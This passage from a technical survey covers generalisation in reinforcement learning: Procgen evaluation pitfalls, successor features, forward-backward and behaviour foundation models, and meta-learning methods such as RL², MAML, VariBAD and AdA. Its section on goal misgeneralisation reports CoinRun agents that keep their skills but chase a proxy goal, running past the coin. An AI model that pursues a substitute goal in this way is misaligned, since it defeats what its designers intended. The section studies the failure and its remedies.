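|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The agents learned a lot about the training levels but did no better than chance on new ones. Random play also scored lower on the new levels, probably because they happened to be slightly harder. After 8 million steps, greedy evaluation gave returns of 1.16 on the training levels and 0.45 on the new ones. Both returns were below the floor, so the smaller gap of 0.71 is not evidence of better generalization.

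Keshari also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test agents on new levels, and all eleven use sampled actions for PPO and similar algorithms. In nine, the evaluation code doesn't set this explicitly, so the researchers may never have considered the choice. Six report a running average of test scores collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the policy. Keshari examined only the code and doesn't claim that any published result is wrong.

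The study's most important limitation is its small training budget. After 8 million steps, the average normalised test score was only 0.19. Keshari also left out the reward scaling that PPO normally uses in Procgen, and ran only 16 copies of each game in parallel instead of the usual 64. Policies usually become more deterministic with further training, which brings sampled and greedy actions closer together. Three games had longer runs of 25 million steps, but Miner, the most striking case, was not among them. In StarPilot and FruitBot, the greedy and sampled returns from these runs differed by less than 10%, but in Heist the greedy return was 0.92 and the sampled return 3.00.

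The random floor is also easy to beat. Keshari's Dodgeball agents beat it, but they scored slightly less than a policy trained with a blank screen. He acknowledges that he chose his main statistical tests after seeing a first set of results.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Nearly all of the audited projects use sampled actions, so the choice between sampled and greedy actions probably hasn't distorted most comparisons between them. It would matter if a new study used greedy actions and copied its baseline scores from older papers. In Keshari's Miner runs, switching from sampled to greedy actions lowered the score by 5.3 points, which is more than the 2 points by which the best method in Zisselman and colleagues' table beat PPO.

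On Heist, PPO, IDAAC and three other established methods had test returns between 2.4 and 3.5 in Zisselman and colleagues' comparison. These returns are all near or below Keshari's floor of 3.15, so the differences between them are weak evidence that any of the five methods generalises better than the others. ExpGen's return of 7.4 is far above the floor. Comparing these returns with the floor is only approximate because the two studies used different samples of levels.

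Even the choice of test levels can change a conclusion. Procgen picks them at random unless the experimenter fixes a seed. Keshari compared his two image networks on three samples of new Heist levels without retraining them, and the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. Ghosh and colleagues found that LEEP clearly beat PPO in Dodgeball, but in Zisselman and colleagues' table it scores slightly lower than PPO. In Miner, LEEP's return of 1.1 is about that of random play, and its training return was only 1.9, so it had failed to learn the game. Comparisons are most reliable when all methods are retrained with the same budget and the final policies are tested on the same levels, with actions chosen in the same way. Measuring the return of random play adds only a few minutes.

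### The value and limits of generated levels

The main argument for generated levels is that they make memorisation useless. In one experiment with Procgen's easy levels, Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order, as most Atari games do, and an agent moved on only after completing the current level. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned worked on other levels.

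Generated levels also contain combinations that no experimenter thought of testing. Using 16 games makes it harder to tune an algorithm to just one. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition held at NeurIPS 2020 as the first reinforcement learning contest to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks.

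Kirk and colleagues object that when levels are purely generated, experimenters can't tell which factor caused a failure, because a new seed changes the layout, colours and enemies at once. Seeds also have no meaningful order, since level 201 is no more similar to level 200 than level 5,000 is. Experimenters can therefore choose how many levels to train on, but they can't use seeds to separate interpolation from extrapolation. Explore-Go's results were mixed, for example, and in the 11 games without a clear effect, researchers can't tell from the scores whether agents still relied on the background or couldn't cope with new layouts.

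Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated levels with factors the experimenter can control. For example, after training an agent on 200 mazes, an experimenter could test it on the same mazes in new colours and on new mazes in the old colours. If the agent solved 90% of the training mazes, 88% of the recoloured ones and 55% of the new ones, new layouts would be the main problem, and training with more varied colours would help little.

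## Experiments in which the reward or goal changes

A robot stands halfway between a door and a window. It earns 1 for reaching the door in half of the test episodes and 1 for reaching the window in the other half. Each episode ends when it reaches either one. The robot's observations don't depend on which is the goal, so its policy must choose the door with the same probability p in both cases. It earns p on average when the door is the goal and 1 − p when the window is. As in Biedenkapp's toy example with a hidden context, every policy therefore averages one half unless an extra input indicates the goal.

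When only the reward changes, the observations stay the same, so a policy cannot tell from them what the new goal is. If the policy receives the reward as an input and the episode continues after a wrong choice, it can adapt during the test by trying one goal and then another. Otherwise, the designer has to supply the new goal, and the research problem is how to use that information without retraining. Changed dynamics rarely set such a hard limit, because a policy with memory can respond to their effects, and some behaviors may work without adjustment, such as a walking robot's cautious gait on different floors.

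### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the dynamics stay fixed and that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

Here φ is a list of numbers that describe one step (not the observation function), and w gives the worth of each. A new goal is a new w. The *successor features* ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect after taking action a in state s. They satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

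ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore estimate ψ once, and the policy's value under any new weights is then just ψ(s, a)·w.

An agent that has stored several policies can evaluate all of them in this way. *Generalised policy improvement* takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

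π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a)·w

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, with a cup two steps to its left and a book three steps to its right. The first feature is 1 when the robot picks up the cup, and the second is 1 when it picks up the book. One stored policy fetches the cup and stops, and the other fetches the book and stops. With γ = 0.9, the successor features at the start are as follows.

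| First step, then stored policy | Cup feature | Book feature | Value if both are worth 1 | Value if the book is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then cup policy | 0.90 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| Left, then book policy | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| Right, then cup policy | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Right, then book policy | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | **2.43** |

If both objects are worth 1, the robot goes left and fetches the cup. The cup policy then has no remaining value but the book policy still does, so the robot turns round and fetches the book. Its return is 1.43, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for the stored policies on their own. If the book is worth 3, the robot fetches the book first and its return is 2.91. Both returns are the highest possible, although the robot never trained on either task.

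Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact successor features, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new task:

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (φ_max · min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of stored task j, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has solved. Like the simulation lemma, the bound is loose. In the corridor it allows a loss of 20 when both objects are worth 1, although the actual loss is zero. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the new weights would have to lie within 0.005 of a stored task's weights.

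In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Q-learning with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies in another way, and that method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so this was transfer with further training. In a second experiment, which was closer to a zero-shot test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 targets, and its performance on the other 8 also improved. However, the designers had built the test goals into the features, which were the distances to all 12 targets.

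### Two ways in which the method fails

Suppose a box now blocks the corridor on the robot's left. The stored successor features still give "left" a value of 0.90, so the robot pushes against the box at every step and earns nothing, although the book policy would have earned 0.81. The combined policy is therefore no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the stored ones. The robot can keep the weights, but it has to relearn the successor features.

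The other failure occurs when the features can't express the new reward. If the robot should now stand one step to its right, neither pick-up feature records that it has arrived, so no weights describe the task and every action has a value of zero. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that the loss can still be bounded when the features can't express the reward exactly. If the closest reward they can express is wrong by at most δ per step, any policy's value under that reward is wrong by at most δ/(1−γ), which adds at most 2δ/(1−γ) to the loss. For the robot that has to stand still, δ is 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

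Obvious features can fail too. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that a robot's coordinates x and y fully describe its position in a maze, but a reward of the form ax + by can't single out a goal in the middle. Such a reward only grows in one direction. On a ring of 12 positions, however, the two features cos(2πs/12) and sin(2πs/12) of the position s are enough to specify any goal g, because they can be weighted to give cos(2π(s−g)/12), which is highest at g and falls on both sides.

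### Forward-backward representations

The *forward-backward* method learns features from the dynamics, so a designer doesn't have to supply them. It starts from M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to each state s′. A policy's value is the sum of M(s, a, s′)·r(s′) over all states. For example, 3 expected discounted visits to a state with reward 1 and 2 to a state with reward 5 give a value of 13.

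M is far too large to store for every policy. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, it has 4 million entries for just one. The method therefore approximates it as a product of two shorter lists of numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)·ρ(s′)

ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data, and z is a vector that selects one policy from a whole family. With lists of length 50, F and B need only 250,000 numbers for one policy in the example. Training uses recorded transitions without rewards and samples many different vectors z. When someone supplies a reward, the agent computes

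z = average of r(s)·B(s) over the data

and then always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. To reach a particular state, it sets z to that state's B.

If the factorisation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward function, but in a continuous environment an exact factorisation would need infinitely long lists. With lists of 50 numbers, the guarantee covers only a 50-dimensional family of rewards, so the method has the same kind of limit as successor features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls the training "pseudo reward-free" because each sampled z already represents a reward.

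Touati and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze with 20 goals, and three robots that had to stand, walk, run, jump or flip. The agents learned from three data sets that exploration programs had collected without using the task rewards. The researchers then gave the agents 10,000 states labelled with rewards to define each robot task. For comparison, they trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, separately for each task on the same data with rewards. The forward-backward agents reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best data set. The best of ten versions of successor features reached 74%.

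All four environments were deterministic, and the dynamics never changed. The researchers define a test as zero-shot only if it supplies the reward function itself. If a test reveals the task through reward samples, they call it "few-shot" with no planning. Later work identifies further weaknesses. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning from a fixed data set can produce errors for actions outside it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the method may not find the best policy, which is to act uniformly at random.

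### Behaviour foundation models

A *behaviour foundation model* is a single pre-trained policy that can carry out many tasks when given a description of each. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test of new rewards on such a model in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. They trained a forward-backward model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. The training used 30 million steps of interaction with the simulator and 8,902 motion-capture clips (about 29 hours) of people walking, dancing and doing housework. The clips contained no actions or rewards.

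The clips guide the model's exploration, because most ways of moving a humanoid body end in a fall and a model that explores without guidance learns little of use. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the model's movements from those in the clips, and the policy earned a bonus for movements that this network could not distinguish from human ones.

The model was then tested on 45 reward functions, for movements such as jumping or moving forward, and on 50 poses to reach. It also had to reproduce 990 motion clips held back from its training. The specialists in the table trained separately on each reward, pose or clip, including the held-back clips.

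| Method | Average return on 45 rewards | Poses reached | Held-back clips reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| Planning with the simulator | 179 | 73% | not tested |
| Base model, 25 million weights | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| Largest model, 288 million weights | 180 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE, an earlier zero-shot method | 106 | 22% | 40% |

The base model reached 61% of the specialists' return on average across the individual rewards, and the largest model reached 72%. The comparison slightly favours the specialists, because their scores on rewards and poses are the best of five training runs. Planning took at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, compared with 12 seconds for the base model.

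Return also understates how well the model did what people wanted. Fifty judges compared videos of the base model and the specialists on the same tasks. Both carried out the rewarded behaviours about equally often, but the judges found the base model's movements more human-like in 83% of the comparisons. A reward for forward speed doesn't specify a normal gait, which the model learned from the clips. Training on the clips also limits the model. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with movements unlike those in the clips, including movements on the ground, and that it can't handle objects or find its way through a building.

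*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the forward-backward approach to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, which could follow motions, reach poses and respond to new reward functions without retraining. The term "behavior foundation model" also covers systems such as MaskedMimic and HOVER, which, according to *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025), train a policy to follow partly hidden descriptions of a target motion. Such a policy can accept many goals, but it has no general way to accept an arbitrary reward function.

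### The moved coin

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward function has not changed, if two goals always coincided in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more variety than most Procgen agents get. The coin was always at the right end of the level in training, but in testing it was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided enemies and pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for a different goal.

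The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so even an agent that ignores it sometimes collects it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent also survives longer than the program, so it would collect the coin more often even if it ignored it.

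Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a better control. They trained agents with a different algorithm and tested them with the moved coin either visible or invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward in both cases, so seeing the coin hardly affected them. Langosco and colleagues, however, had found that agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it. The coin may have weakly influenced some agents, but the results of all three studies indicate that it was not their main target.

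"Running to the end" is only one possible description of what the agents learned. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But PPO's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

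### Which substitute an agent learns

In a maze experiment from the same study, agents were trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour outweighed shape. In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though the effect varied by feature, with crosses having the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. The two results are compatible because the first experiment tested only one pair of shapes.

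Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. For 90% of unseen pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents also remained somewhat attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second, so an agent's behaviour in a new environment can depend on tasks it no longer trains on. The study used one kind of network and one training run per agent.

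### Training levels that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the goals in some training levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere.

It is surprising that so few levels are enough, because an agent loses little reward by ignoring the coin. If it still hits the coin 55% of the time, it loses 45% of the reward in 2% of the levels, or 0.9% overall. Such a small loss isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. In two of the three grid games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), agents learned that goal only when about 10% of training levels separated it from the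 substitute. In the third, 1% was enough, so the 2% figure for CoinRun isn't a general rule.

They propose training on the levels with the highest *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own return. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the training program selects more of those levels. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the permitted levels.

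In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels separated the goals, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest method worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact best return for each level, which designers rarely know. With estimated returns, one method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The approach also requires that the reward is correct in levels that separate the goals and that the program can produce such levels. The program may be unable to produce them if its designer never thought of moving the cheese.

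### A lost skill or a wrong goal

Return alone doesn't reveal why an agent failed. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels with moved coins, and a coin is worth 10.

| Agent | Collects the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the coin, handles obstacles well | 55 | 40 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Heads for the coin, handles obstacles badly | 55 | 0 | 45 | 5.5 |

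The two agents differ only in the middle columns. The first needs training levels in which the coin moves, and the second needs more practice with obstacles.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles. It kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them, and earned less than it would have by doing nothing.

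The two groups define goal misgeneralisation slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent receive low reward while appearing to pursue some goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that it could perform it after a little further training. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal explicitly.

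A result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that CoinRun agents meet the stricter definition. Their proprietary method inferred two possible goals from unlabelled test levels, and a person chose the right one. After another 100,000 training steps, 0.05% of the original number, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. They present this as a solution to the problem, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the result isn't evidence of zero-shot generalisation because the agent trained in the test environment.

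Langosco and colleagues also tried to define the distinction mathematically. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that chose each move based on what was directly in front of it. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 7% for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. They had constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For games like CoinRun, it is more practical to count the outcomes separately and repeat the test with an invisible coin.

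## Experiments in which the agent adapts during the test

If a robot can't tell whether its goal is the door or the window and gets only one attempt per goal, its average reward is 0.5 out of a possible 1. If the goal stays the same for ten attempts and the robot remembers the results, it has to guess only once, and its average reward per attempt rises to 0.95. A zero-shot test doesn't measure this improvement because it scores a single episode. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to use their first steps or episodes in a new task to find out what has changed.

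### When exploring first pays

The value of exploring depends on how much time the agent has left to use what it learns. For example, suppose a slot machine has two arms, and the left arm always pays 0.6. The right arm pays 1 on every pull in 40% of machines and nothing in the others. One pull of the right arm therefore pays only 0.4 on average, but it shows the agent which kind of machine it is playing. The table gives the expected total reward.

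| Strategy | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 3 pulls | 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Right first, then the better arm | 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.92 | 7.24 |
| Guess the machine before each pull and act on the guess | 0.52 | 1.14 | 1.81 | 7.00 |
| Know the machine in advance | 0.76 | 1.52 | 2.28 | 7.60 |

With ten pulls, trying the right arm first scores 10 on 40% of machines and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 on the rest, for an average of 7.24. This is the best strategy with three or more pulls, but with one or two the agent should stay with the left arm. If the first pull doesn't count towards the score, trying the right arm first is better even when only one scored pull follows.

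The *Bayes-adaptive MDP* generalises this calculation. The agent starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and dynamics, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. Its belief after t steps is

bₜ = p(R, T | s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, …, sₜ)

The agent treats the pair (s, b) as its state. The *Bayes-optimal* policy maximises the expected return over a horizon of H⁺ steps, which may span several episodes:

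J⁺(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R⁺(sₜ, bₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)]

R⁺ is the expected reward under the updated belief. In the slot machine, the belief is the probability that the right arm pays. It starts at 0.4 and becomes 0 or 1 after one pull of that arm. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal policy gathers information only to the extent that this raises its return within the horizon. The epistemic POMDP applies the same reasoning to an agent that has seen too few training levels.

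Computing this policy exactly is feasible only for the smallest problems, so researchers have trained networks to approximate it or to adapt quickly in some other way.

### RL²: a memory that does the learning

In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues use a recurrent network to do all the adaptation. At each step, the network receives the observation, its previous action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same task and is cleared at the start of a new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. During the test, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The name refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one.

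Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on slot machines whose arms each give a reward of 1 with a different unknown probability. They compared it with the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal when the number of pulls is unlimited and later rewards count for less.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
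| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the classical method, the Gittins index, except on the largest problem, where it did worse. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trained it in RL² had failed to find that strategy.

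They also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it had remembered something about where the target was. In larger mazes, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 92% of small mazes but only 71% of large ones. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

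### MAML: a starting point for gradient steps

RL² has to learn its own way of learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, keep ordinary gradient descent and learn only where it should start. Their method, MAML, looks for initial weights θ from which one or a few updates produce a good policy for any task in the training distribution. For task i, the inner update is

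θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

where L_i is the loss, here the negative of the expected return, and α is the step size. The agent collects some episodes with θ, makes this update, and collects new episodes with θᵢ′. The outer update then changes the starting point to reduce the loss after adaptation, summed over a batch of tasks:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ L_i(θᵢ′)

Because θᵢ′ depends on θ, the outer gradient contains second derivatives of the loss.

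A one-parameter policy shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Let the loss be 4.5θ² in task A and 0.5(θ − 10)² in task B, with a step size of α = 0.1. One update removes 90% of the distance to the optimum in task A but only 10% in task B, because A's loss curves more sharply. MAML therefore starts θ near B's optimum and relies on the update to move it toward A's when the task is A.

| Training | Starting θ | Total loss before updating | Total loss after one update |
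|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on both tasks | 1 | 45 | 32.9 |
| MAML | 9 | 365 | 4.1 |

A zero-shot test would rank the MAML starting point far below the ordinary one, although it is much better after a single update.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" that had to run at a new speed or in a new direction. MAML reached good performance in two or three gradient steps, much faster than starting from random weights or from a policy pre-trained on all the tasks. Starting from the pre-trained policy was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. A policy trained to run both forwards and backwards without knowing which is wanted learns a compromise, which may be a poor starting point for adaptation.

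Each gradient step used 20 or 40 episodes of 200 environment steps, so the agent had to collect 4,000 or 8,000 environment steps before its behaviour changed, whereas RL² can change its behaviour after one.

### VariBAD and PEARL: inferring the task

VariBAD, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, uses a recurrent encoder to turn past experience into a probability distribution over a short vector that describes the task. The policy receives this distribution as input, so it can act differently when it is uncertain about the task.

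The encoder learns together with a decoder that has to predict the states and rewards of the whole task from m. At each time t, training maximises

E_q[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | τ_:t) ‖ q(m | τ_:t−1))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, τ_:t is the experience up to time t, and τ is the full record, including steps the agent hasn't taken yet. The second term penalizes changing the belief more than the new evidence requires. To predict the future, m must contain information about places the agent hasn't visited, such as where the goal might still be. During the test, the agent uses neither the decoder nor any gradient steps. Without the decoder and its objective, VariBAD reduces to RL².

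In one experiment, the agent had to find a hidden goal in a 5 × 5 grid, starting each 15-step episode in a corner. The Bayes-optimal strategy searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, goes straight to the goal. From the third episode on, VariBAD did as well as an agent that was told where the goal was. *Posterior sampling*, which corresponds to the guessing strategy in the slot machine example, picks one possible goal at random, goes there and then picks another. It needed six episodes because it kept crossing cells it had already ruled out.

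Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL, which uses a learned form of posterior sampling, in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. Its encoder produces a normal distribution over the task vector z for each observed transition, then multiplies these distributions to get a combined one. If 25 of them have the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has a fifth of that standard deviation. The agent samples a z, acts on it for a whole episode, and then updates the distribution with the transitions it observed.

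PEARL's main advantage is that it needs less training experience. The policy can learn from all stored experience, however old, while the encoder learns from recent experience that resembles what it will receive in a test. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods on six simulated control benchmarks. Its disadvantage is that an agent using posterior sampling never takes an action just to gain information. For example, a robot that samples one possible building layout and acts as if that layout were certain has no reason to stop and read a map.

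Zintgraf and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of simulated running and walking tasks. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and they performed nearly as well in that episode as a policy that was given the task as input. PEARL performed well from the third episode. Two methods related to MAML needed far more experience. Two of the four sets contained only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so a few steps were enough to identify the task.

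### Memory and the end of an episode

A policy with memory that is trained by ordinary domain randomisation is a meta-learner. Beck and colleagues show this by writing meta-reinforcement learning as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the task's identity. The best policy therefore depends on past observations, such as a walking robot's first few slips on a floor of unknown friction. A network with memory earns more reward by using these observations, even if the designer never intended it to adapt. Some walking robots have a separate module for adaptation.

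*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that agents with memory generalise well to unseen dynamics after training on many dynamics. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* calls this effect "emergent meta-learning" and proposes that it appears when the training environments are too varied for a network of limited size to memorise a solution for each.

Whether a test of an agent with memory counts as zero-shot depends on where an episode ends. Suppose a robot walks on the same floor ten times, for 20 seconds each time. If each walk is an episode and the program clears the memory between walks, these are ten zero-shot tests. If the program keeps the memory and counts the ten walks as one long episode, they are a single test of adaptation, although the robot, the floor and the number of steps are the same.

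Whether training clears the agent's memory also affects what the policy learns. If it does so after every fall, the agent cannot benefit from a risky experiment that ends in a fall, because it forgets the result. Policies in meta-reinforcement learning also usually receive the reward as an input, so they can detect a hidden change of goal. Many domain-randomised policies do not receive the reward.

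### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The early experiments used narrow families of tasks. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained a memory-based agent on a far larger family in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, sees a 3D world through a first-person camera and receives a description of its goal. Each task has rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close, leaving a purple cube. Some or all of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by trying combinations, some of which destroy objects it needs.

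The task generator, XLand 2.0, can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the largest training pool held 25 billion. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, the agent had between one and six attempts at each task.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The best of the curricula tested keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on these. It estimates regret from the agent's last attempt at each task, after the agent has had time to adapt, so it tends to select tasks the agent still has not mastered after practice.

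AdA uses a transformer as its memory. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, can look back at individual earlier moments. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in these tasks. When trained from scratch, a network whose transformer had 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million. The larger network did better when it first learned to match the choices of a smaller, trained agent.

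The main test used 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. The score was the reward in the final attempt, relative to a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks, so reward lost while exploring in earlier attempts didn't count. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from going from one attempt to two. With a single attempt, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt did not reduce zero-shot performance here.

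On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's median score rose with practice about as fast as that of human players, who may have lost points to lag in the game. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations are extremely rare in its training tasks. AdA also stopped improving after 13 attempts when it had trained with at most six. Giving it a longer memory didn't help unless it also trained with more attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts helped, especially with a longer memory, and the agent then kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

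More varied training also helped. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the additional tasks.

### Algorithm distillation and in-context reinforcement learning

Researchers now use the term *in-context reinforcement learning* for agents that improve from the experience in their input while their weights stay fixed, as AdA and RL² do. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that a network can learn to do this by imitation alone. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its poor early episodes to its good late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the long history before it.

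The history must cover enough episodes to show the policy improving, so that the transformer has to predict the next improvement to predict the next action accurately. With a history of only a few steps, it can simply copy the current policy. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history, acts, and adds the results to its own input. In one test, it had to find an invisible goal on a grid from the reward alone. Laskin and colleagues report that across several environments the transformer needed less data to learn than the algorithm it had imitated.

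Another experiment changed the distribution of tasks. In training, the reward on a ten-armed slot machine was under an odd-numbered arm 95% of the time, and in the test it was under an even-numbered arm equally often. RL² and algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm, both did well on machines like those in training, but algorithm distillation did better on the changed ones. A likely reason is that RL² trains for the highest reward on the training machines, which favours trying odd arms first, whereas the imitated algorithm treats all arms alike until it has evidence. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour did poorly in both tests, since that behaviour doesn't show how to find the right arm.

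In 2023, Jonathan Lee and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action from a sample of interactions with a task, rather than to maximize reward. In 2024, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu returned to learning from reward with AMAGO, a system that uses transformers with long memories.

### Learned world models that adapt from context

By 2026, several groups were applying the same idea to *world models*, networks that predict what an action will do. A planner can use these predictions to choose actions. In *Scaling to Adapt* (November 2026), Yan, Dong and colleagues tested how well a world model with fixed weights can adapt to new dynamics.

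The simplest environment is a grid in which hidden rules alter the effect of each command. One rule turns every move by 90 degrees, another adds a wind that pushes the agent south, and another makes the agent bounce off walls. The models trained on nine rules, one at a time, and the test combined these rules in ten pairs. Before each test, the models received up to 256 examples from the new environment, each consisting of an image, a random action and the next image. The models predicted the agent's next position correctly in 31.6% of cases without examples and in 69.3% with 256 examples.

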